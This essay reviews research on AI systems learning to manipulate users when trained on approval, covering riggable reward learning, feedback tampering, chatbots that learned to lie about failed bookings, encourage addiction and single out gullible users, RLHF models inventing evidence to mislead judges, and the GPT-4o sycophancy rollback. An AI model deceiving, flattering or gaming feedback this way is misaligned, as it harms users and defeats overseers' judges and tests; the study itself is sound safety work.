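A process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others but preserves weighted averages and how histories select among the candidates. So a riggable process may do no damage with the reward functions it has. If the mother were also the easier parent to ask, for example, the child would lose nothing by going to her. But a designer who doesn't know in advance which reward functions the AI will consider can't rely on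 the process being harmless.

### What the person would have answered

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, and they illustrate it with an envelope. If we tell an AI to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, and it obeys, the process is uninfluenceable. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the AI on. It can still write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

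To apply this generally, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$. The agent then aims at the reward function that the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that default:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

For the savings assistant, the default could be the plain explanation of the plan. The assistant's goal would be whatever the user would have wanted after hearing that explanation. Frightening the user wouldn't change this goal, so the assistant would have no reason to do it to get an easier one.

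Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated world of twelve squares. Money lay one square north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money was worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor's, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. Entering a parent's square counted as asking, and an agent that asked neither parent kept weighting the two reward functions equally.

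The experiment compared two agents that learned by trial and error. The standard agent used this rule unchanged. The counterfactual agent had a default policy of walking straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. Each set-up was run 1,000 times.

| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
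|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would answer "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, returns for the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would answer "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but its rule gives it the banker's reward function only if it asks her. It therefore spends four extra moves asking, though it learns nothing new. When both parents would answer "doctor", asking would leave it with the doctor's reward function and little to gain, so it asks nobody and values the money at half of 10. Under the correct reward function, the money is worth nothing and the move reduces its reward.

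When the parents' answers are independent, the learning process is unriggable, and the agent asks the father only because he is closer. This saves a little time if the parents agree, but if they disagree, the agent pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, which brings its average down to 2.45. An AI can therefore lose much of the value of its work by consulting whoever is most convenient.

The researchers wrote the learning rule by hand, so we can't infer from the experiment how often trained systems behave like this. But it shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without anyone giving it a goal of manipulating.

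This remedy depends heavily on the choice of default policy. In the gridworld, the mother's answer was correct only because the default led to her, and a default that led to the father would have made his answer correct instead. A savings assistant's designers would likewise have to decide what counts as a plain explanation, and whoever words it has some influence over the answer. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a process based on asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they leave as an open problem.

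They also concede that if people can modify a learning process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable", because the AI's behaviour can affect the changes people make. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal rigorously in advance. But developers turned to human feedback partly because they couldn't do that and wanted to correct mistakes as they appeared.

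### Feedback tampering as a path through the user

The counterfactual method also appears in an earlier paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019). Everitt and Hutter call the underlying problem feedback tampering, in which the agent influences the feedback that trains its reward function. They distinguish this from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing how the reward is computed, as the vacuum robot did when it dumped its dirt. Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to an incentive for feedback tampering.

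Everitt and Hutter analyse such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. A simple diagram for the savings assistant has four points: the pitch, the user's state (both their finances and their frame of mind), the feedback and the assistant's score. One arrow runs from the pitch to the user's state. Another runs from the state to the score, because the score depends on how things turn out for the user. The state also has an arrow to the feedback, and the feedback has one to the score, because the feedback determines which reward function calculates the score.

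The assistant can therefore affect its score in two ways. It can improve the user's situation (pitch → state → score), or it can change the user so that they give more convenient feedback (pitch → state → feedback → score). Everitt and Hutter count the second as an incentive to tamper, and their remedies remove the arrow from feedback to score.

In uninfluenceable reward modelling, as in an assistance game, the score depends on the user's actual preferences, and the feedback is only evidence about them. The assistant still has a reason to affect the feedback, but only to make it more informative. Even this can cause harm, since the assistant might forcefully interrogate the user to find out what they want.

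The agent also needs to know how far to trust the feedback it gets. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, the intended task is to collect diamonds, and the agent can consult an expert or a fool. The expert's feedback reflects the task, while the fool's rewards diamonds and worthless rocks alike. If the agent's model treats the two as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers. The savings assistant made the same kind of mistake when it gave ratings made in fear the same weight as ratings made calmly.

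Counterfactual reward modelling replaces the actual feedback with the feedback the agent would have received under a safe policy. Everitt and Hutter suggest training that policy in a simulation until it is reasonably competent, but no further. In the example, the safe policy stays in the half of the map where only the expert lives, so the agent can trust the resulting feedback.

The agent still has to predict feedback that nobody gave. For question-answering systems, Everitt and Hutter mention Armstrong's proposal to choose at random whether the user reads each answer, which would supply real cases where the answer had no influence on the user. They also warn that a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that people wouldn't have made under the safe policy. If a user objects only because of something the assistant just did, that objection may not count.

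Everitt and Hutter suggest addressing changes at run time with an agent that plans each action as if its current learning process will stay in place. By its own calculation, such an agent gains nothing from provoking or preventing a change to that process, so people could repair a faulty process without the agent resisting. However, the agent doesn't prepare for such changes or protect people's ability to make them.

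Under all of these remedies, a pitch can still change the person's state and, through it, the score. A critical comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates the problem with an AI that is certain from the start that its reward function counts how often its human teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change this reward function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the AI still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile. The commenter concluded that uninfluenceability needs further constraints, probably based on a model that separates the teacher's mind from the rest of the environment.

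That separation would be hard to make for the savings assistant, because good advice should also improve the user's frame of mind. An assistant whose fixed aim is to make users feel secure about money could achieve this by finding them a sound plan or by reassuring them about a bad one.

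## Do language models trained on approval learn to manipulate?

Researchers wrote the gridworld agents' learning rule by hand, but nobody writes down how a language model should turn ratings into behaviour. A language model can also try to sway people with anything it can put into words. It would fail as the savings assistant does only if some answers that mislead or exploit users earned good ratings, training on those ratings made such answers more common, and the developer overlooked or accepted the change.

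The first direct tests date from 2024. One team trained a model on ratings from simulated users, and another asked people to check the work of models before and after RLHF. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from people using chatbots, including users of a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Chatbot companies collect thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs for free, so they have a commercial reason to train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this might do by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model that had already been through safety training.

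A second language model played the users. It rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view, and the researchers averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each rating $k$ by the probability $p(k)$ that the model assigned to it:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. In most runs, the chatbot held 160 conversations per environment in each round, which gave ten of each. KTO, a training method that uses separate good and bad examples instead of paired answers, then made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the good ones and less likely to write ones like the bad. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the scores stopped rising.

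The conversations covered four situations. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as drinking or gambling, and gave high ratings to answers that supported the habit. The chatbot learned to encourage the habit. One simulated user, a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets, asked for permission to take medication from her pharmacy and sell it. The chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

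In the second situation, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if there had been no error, or to talk users out of the booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

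In the third situation, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The fourth situation involved political questions. The chatbot already tended to agree with users on these, and it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

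These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised Williams and colleagues because the original model almost always behaved well, except when giving advice on risky actions, and KTO finds new behaviour only by sampling answers at random. They found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma-2 model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In most of these cases, unlike in the frightening savings pitch, the chatbot doesn't change the rating by changing the user's state of mind. The therapy user, for example, wanted encouragement from the start, and the chatbot only had to supply it. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve Everitt and Hutter's term, feedback tampering, for deeper and more lasting changes to people. The advice on risky actions comes closest to the savings pitch, because the chatbot gets better ratings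 by changing what the user does.

### Singling out the users who reward it

Presumably, not everyone who seeks help with an addiction wants a chatbot to encourage it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to harmful answers. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, preferred sound advice. The chatbot could read each user's profile, much as a commercial chatbot can read its saved notes about a user.

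Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful answers while treating nearly everyone else well. A short calculation explains why such a small minority is enough. Let $q$ be the share of gameable users. Suppose a harmful answer scores $g$ points more than a good one with these users and $l$ points less with everyone else. A chatbot that treats all users alike gains from harmful answers only if

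$$qg > (1-q)\,l$$

With $q$ at 0.02, $g$ would have to be more than 49 times as large as $l$. But a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give harmful answers only to gameable users. It then gains $qg$ per user on average, however much the others would dislike those answers. The gain shrinks as the share of gameable users falls, but it never becomes a loss.

The cue that identifies gameable users can be arbitrary. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users, one version gave the two groups profiles that differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to give harmful answers to users who liked red and good ones to users who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had with the original profiles. In another version, the two groups opened with identical information, so the chatbot had to tell them apart by talking to them. It gave harmful answers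 in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, by mistake, in 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded such answers.

A savings assistant that learned the same habit would frighten only users whose records suggested they were anxious, so a calm employee testing it would get the plain explanation.

Williams and colleagues also prompted a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. One user was three days into quitting methamphetamine and worried about staying awake at work. When his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that it needed to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy", then recommended a small dose of the drug. When the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the chatbot suggested alternatives.

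The chatbot's reasoning almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit. It rarely included a harmful motive without such a justification. The AI in the heroin model also counted harm as a benefit, but the resemblance is only suggestive, because the prompt repeatedly pushed the chatbot to give deeper motives and a language model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its answer.

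### Safety data, judges and benchmark scores

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This didn't reduce it much, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four methods: a simple yes-or-no question, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Judges often reduced the harm, but no method was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. Users might never suspect this steering, whereas they would eventually discover a false claim when they turned up without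 a ticket.

The judge failed for two reasons. In the booking and risky-action conversations, it often didn't recognise subtle steering as harmful, although the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed the worst examples, but the chatbot learned from the remaining borderline ones to give harmful answers. Training reinforces whatever the high-scoring examples have in common, so a filter has to remove mild examples of a harmful tendency as well as blatant ones.

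Standard tests also missed much of the problem. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user adds an opinion. Another measures how the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution changes when the user adds a remark, such as that they wrote it. A toxicity test has the model complete unfinished sentences. Chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored no worse on these tests than the original model, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the chatbots' test results, but they kept giving harmful therapy answers.

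These results make sense if the chatbot gives harmful answers only in response to particular cues, such as a lonely gambler asking for permission. Quiz questions don't contain such cues. Williams and colleagues conclude that the developer may have to check the model's answers on the kinds of conversations it trained on, which outside testers usually can't do.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found a related difficulty with testing much newer models. It tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, debating and selling a product with known defects, and ranked them on each task by how often they manipulated. Across the first five tasks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling. The scenarios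 tested how models respond to prompts and incentives, not what training on approval had taught them. But the results suggest that a developer can't assume a savings assistant will be honest about a withdrawal penalty just because it behaved well in a debate.

### How realistic were the simulated users?

The simulation is artificial in some ways. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who take up smoking don't reliably become happier with their chatbot. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

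A larger limitation is that the researchers decided in advance how gameable users would rate harmful answers. The experiment therefore tests what training does with such ratings, and can't show that real people give them. The researchers argue that some people do, because they enjoy validation, judge an answer before its consequences arrive, or can't see what the chatbot did. They add that the 2% result makes this assumption easier to accept, since only a small minority of people would need to rate answers this way.

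In three of the four situations, the simulated raters also ran on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the researchers were training, so some of the chatbot's success may have come from quirks of that model that no person shares. The conversations were also short, with one or two answers from the chatbot. Longer conversations of up to ten steps made training unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm, so the experiment provides little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks.

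Running the same test on real people would mean repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might encourage addiction or theft, then training it on their reactions. Williams and colleagues say this would be expensive and raise ethical problems. Researchers can more safely study the narrower question of whether RLHF makes real people more likely to approve of wrong answers.

### Human judges who became worse at judging

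In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks in which they could check every answer. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word) and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and tests determined whether the program worked.

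Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One was trained against a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other against a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two chatbots. No large set of human judgements existed for programming. In a pilot study, people had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

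The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers to 250 questions per task. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Both were paid for accuracy, with readers earning $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

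| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that judges approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

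The models' answers were barely more correct after training than before, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the middle row, the judges' error rate rose above 50%, so on questions with two possible answers, they did worse after reading the model's argument than they would have by guessing at random.

The judges hadn't become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes with both models and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the set-up, made more errors after RLHF, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether answers were correct, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning as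 such.

The judges' comments help explain how the models misled them. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or cited evidence unrelated to its answer. After training, it built consistent arguments around selected or invented evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which its faulty programs now often passed.

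Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on these models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

This experiment separates approval from preference more cleanly than the simulation does. The study paid the judges for correct verdicts, so they wanted to be correct regardless of what the model wrote. Their approval rose because the model had become better at giving them false beliefs. If the savings assistant learned the same skill, it would be able to argue convincingly that the withdrawal penalty hardly matters.

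However, the judges were paid to check facts and had no personal stake in the answers. The models trained against a reward model or a pair of tests rather than learning from these judges, and their persuasiveness carried over to real people afterwards. Both models had only seven billion parameters. The time limits also favoured answers that only look right at first, whereas someone choosing a savings plan can take longer than three minutes, though many people probably don't.

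### A ChatGPT update that users liked

An update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, provided an accidental test in deployment. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

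OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as for correct, helpful and safe answers. The April update to GPT-4o added one based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a comment in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* that OpenAI had never used this kind of additional reward before, and that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI called it an early assessment, the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI reported no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs-up reward.

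The decision to release the update is better documented. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but these didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but small trials with users went well, and OpenAI gave the trials more weight. The trials measured thumbs-up rates, direct comparisons between answers and how much people used the model. This was partly the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win, so a model that had learned to please people at their own expense would probably have passed.

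OpenAI still noticed the problem within two days of the full release, partly through user feedback. This counts against the idea that a developer who trains on approval will inevitably be fooled. The flattery was blatant, though, and it would be much harder to notice a chatbot discouraging a few users from making a booking. In its first explanation, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and overlooked how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

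Other companies have trained chatbots on how users respond. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to train this way. The pattern fits their simulation, but it doesn't establish that this training caused those cases.

### Do people prefer answers that distort their judgement?

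The favourable trials don't show whether users of the new GPT-4o enjoyed the flattery or put up with it because they liked some other improvement. Training has the same ambiguity. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that preference labels record which answer is better but not why. If a harmful trait often appears in answers that people prefer for other reasons, a reward model can learn to favour that trait too.

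*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used a controlled experiment to isolate the effect of sycophancy. It compared people who received sycophantic answers with people who didn't, and adjusted for differences such as gender, attitudes towards AI and experience with it.

| What participants reported | Estimated effect of sycophancy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
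| Belief that they were in the right | +1.077 | 0.123 |
| Likelihood of repairing the situation | −0.530 | 0.135 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.375 | 0.093 |
| Likelihood of returning to the AI | +0.506 | 0.128 |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +0.294 | 0.085 |
| Moral trust in the AI | +0.307 | 0.100 |

Each estimate is at least three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sycophantic answers made people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends, and the same people rated those answers more highly. Certainty increased most among people who already thought well of AI.

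The experiment doesn't show whether one effect caused the other. People may have rated the answer highly because it had convinced them, or because they liked being agreed with. The difference hardly matters for a system that learns from the ratings, since sycophantic answers score higher either way.

The best evidence from everyday use concerns Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale over 95% of the time.

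Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, only about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. Moderate and severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Claude distorted reality mostly by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and only rarely by inventing facts. When some users asked whether they were crazy to think that people were following them, Claude told them the evidence confirmed that they were being followed.

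Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This was true in all subject areas.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than average. Users who had acted or made judgements against their own values gave far fewer. Some of them had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". This suggests that approval falls when people notice the harm and stays high when they don't. But the evidence is partly circular, because the researchers often identified users in the second group by the regret they expressed, and people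 who regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly.

These ratings have other limits. Each one covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Not every case is manipulation, since users often asked Claude to judge their partner or write their message for them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

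They also tested whether this preference for disempowering answers carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then picked the best answers from larger and larger sets, using a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on judgements of whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless. Picking from larger sets made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So a developer whose preference model is trained on more than users' satisfaction can avoid amplifying the problem, at least on these artificial prompts, but the model may still do nothing to reduce it.

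### Which links hold for real users?

Real people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that distort their judgement. The sycophancy experiment is the strongest evidence for this, and the ratings of Claude are consistent with it. They also become more likely to accept wrong answers after RLHF has made a model more convincing, although researchers have shown this only for fact-checking under time pressure. When OpenAI released the April update, it trusted users' approval over signs that something was wrong.

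Only simulations provide evidence that a chatbot learns to identify susceptible people and save its worst answers for them, to talk people into harmful actions because they will give higher ratings later, and to find subtler methods when a judge blocks the obvious ones. The GPT-4o update is the nearest thing to a real example of training on users' ratings making a model worse for them, but OpenAI changed too much at once for outsiders to tell how much the ratings contributed.

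In a more decisive experiment, researchers would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from users' ratings, then let real people talk to both. The researchers would need to ask those people again weeks later what they thought of the advice, because a user who has accepted a false belief will probably still approve of the advice when the conversation ends.

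## What separates manipulation from legitimate ways of reaching the same goal?

Whether a chatbot has learned to manipulate people depends on which of its effects on them are illegitimate. Suppose the savings assistant's ten-year plan suits the user well. In one conversation, the assistant gives the clear explanation. In another, it gives the frightening pitch about an old age without heating, but says nothing false. Either way, the user signs up, taps thumbs-up and has the same amount of money ten years later.

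Many people would call only the frightening pitch manipulation. The approval and the outcome are the same, so the difference must be in how the assistant got the user to say yes.

### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulation, including nagging, guilt trips and playing up something a person fears. Most philosophical accounts of what these tactics share treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

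Influence literally bypasses reason if it works without any deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis and subliminal advertising do. Hardly any everyday manipulation works this way. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip still thinks about what to do, and so does the frightened user, who compares the plan with a cold old age. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a looser version in which manipulation is hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. But manipulation can be obvious to its target, as when a teenager nags a parent for a new phone.

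Another version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. A graphic warning about texting while driving works through fear and may teach the driver nothing new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative. Like the frightening pitch, it makes a real danger vivid. We could say that emotions are sometimes part of good reasoning, but we would then need to know which appeals to emotion are acceptable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that is close to the original question.

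The philosopher Massimo Renzo suggests that a manipulator uses a person's reasoning and deliberately makes it go wrong. On his account, people can be manipulated into doing what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. This describes the frightened user well, because the plan's low fees are a good reason to buy it and dread is a poor one. But "reason" has several meanings, and dread might be a good reason from the user's point of view.

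Trickery accounts treat manipulation as a broader kind of deception that isn't limited to causing false beliefs. In Robert Noggle's version, a manipulator may also try to fix someone's attention on something that matters little, or produce an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. On this view, the frightening pitch is manipulative if it makes the user more afraid than their finances warrant. The same words might produce a reasonable amount of fear in someone who is heading for poverty. Nagging and emotional blackmail are the usual counterexamples, because they can work on people who have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions.

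Supporters of trickery accounts disagree about whether the belief or emotion has to be faulty in fact, or only in the manipulator's opinion. The difference matters for an AI that relies on human approval. The AI in the heroin model counted the craving it was about to cause as the person's preference, so by its own standard the craving wasn't faulty. If manipulation requires the manipulator to recognise the fault, that AI didn't manipulate the person.

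Pressure accounts concern unpleasant consequences, short of coercion, that someone attaches to a refusal. For example, a doctor may make clear that they will be upset if a patient turns down a drug. Pure misdirection is manipulation without pressure, so most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works this way. The savings assistant doesn't threaten the user with anything, so a pressure account probably wouldn't count its pitch as manipulation.

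Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would cover more cases, but it wouldn't explain why the two belong together. Noggle has since proposed that both cause people to make mistakes, with pressure leading them to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of conditions can define manipulation, and that cases resemble its clearest examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

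### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These accounts were written mainly with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers systems that might manipulate people without their designers intending it, and identifies four features that a definition could include.

| Feature | Meaning | Clear explanation | Frightening pitch |
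|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward in training | Yes, it earns a thumbs-up | Yes, it earns a thumbs-up |
| Intent | The system acts as if it is planning how to reach an objective | Possibly | Possibly |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Probably low | Probably higher |
| Harm | The person is worse off than if the system hadn't acted | No | No, apart from some distress |

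Incentives don't distinguish the two pitches, because both earn the same reward. An incentive is also neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance, and a system with an incentive may never discover how to act on it. But Carroll and colleagues consider incentives crucial because they expect them to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

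The requirement of intent is meant to exclude accidents. One possible test for intent is whether a system changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change. If frightened users stopped signing up and the assistant switched to explaining fees, it would evidently be choosing its pitches by their results. But an assistant that chose the clear explanation by its results would also pass, so the test doesn't distinguish the frightening pitch from the clear explanation.

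The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker requirement from Michael Klenk, who thinks manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to them. This can apply to an algorithm that tries many messages and keeps whichever works best. Oddly, it can also apply to the savings assistant's clear explanation of the fees. If the assistant cares only about thumbs-ups, it explains the fees only because explanations happen to work on this user, so the explanation would count as manipulation. That may be a fair judgement of the assistant, but the user has still learned what they needed to know.

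Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This would exclude open nagging, which most people would call manipulation. Covertness is also hard to measure, because users can be wrong about what a system did, and asking them whether it changed their minds may prompt them to say yes.

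Suppose an assistant tried to get a user to sign up for a service, either by clearly explaining the fees or by making a frightening pitch, and then told the user that it had chosen its words because they got similar people to sign up. The explanation should remain persuasive because the fees would be the same. The frightening pitch would probably lose some of its force, although people can stay afraid after they see through an attempt to scare them.

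The absence of harm doesn't settle whether influence is manipulative either. People disagree about whether nudges are manipulative even when they agree that the nudges benefit the people they influence. Measuring harm also requires judging which changes in a person are bad, and Carroll and colleagues expect those judgements to be politically contentious. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid those judgements, but it would include influence that we want. For example, a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises has to influence what the student believes in order to be useful.

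### Explanation uses the same methods

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the heroin model, argued in 2019 that it may be impossible to specify manipulation without relying on human values. Almost any AI has a reason to influence people, either because it needs them to do something or because its goal concerns their state of mind. Even a friendly AI would aim for people to be happy instead of miserable. So designers can't identify manipulation just by checking whether an AI aims to influence people.

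The AI's methods don't identify manipulation either. A well-meaning AI explaining something important to a person who knows much less than it does will simplify, leave out details, emphasise whatever helps and play down whatever would confuse. A skilled manipulator does the same. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because true statements can mislead. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. Armstrong adds that an AI could tell the whole truth and still manipulate people through the order in which it presents the facts.

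The only difference he could find was whether the person understands the situation better afterwards. This is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for it gives the AI a state of mind to produce in the person. People also usually object to manipulation because of its means, whereas this criterion depends on the result.

A reader responded with an example in which better understanding isn't enough. A player choosing between two slot machines expects A to pay 1 on average and B to pay 2, with an uncertainty (variance) of 1 about each. The true averages are 1/2 for A and 2/3 for B, so the player is too optimistic about both but correctly prefers B.

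Someone now shows the player a series of genuine payouts from B. To put numbers on this, suppose that individual payouts also have a variance of 1 and that the ones on show average 2/3. After $n$ of them, a player who follows Bayes' theorem expects B to pay

$$\frac{2+\tfrac{2}{3}n}{1+n}$$

This equals 1 after three payouts and about 0.93 after four. The player still expects A to pay 1, so after the fourth payout they switch to A and lose an average of 1/6 per play. All the information was true, and the player's beliefs are more accurate than before, but their choice is worse. The reader thought doing this on purpose should count as manipulation.

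The savings assistant could do the same by showing a user one account's disappointing record without correcting their equally inflated hopes for another. The user's understanding therefore has to cover the alternatives that matter to the choice, and deciding which ones matter takes some judgement about what the user cares about.

Another reader objected that teachers measure understanding without much trouble. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination, so even judgments about teaching depend on people's values. He accepted that explanation can be defined, but wasn't confident that anyone could define manipulation-free explanation. The reader whose question had prompted the argument thought it showed only that simple definitions fail, and that proving no definition exists would be much harder.

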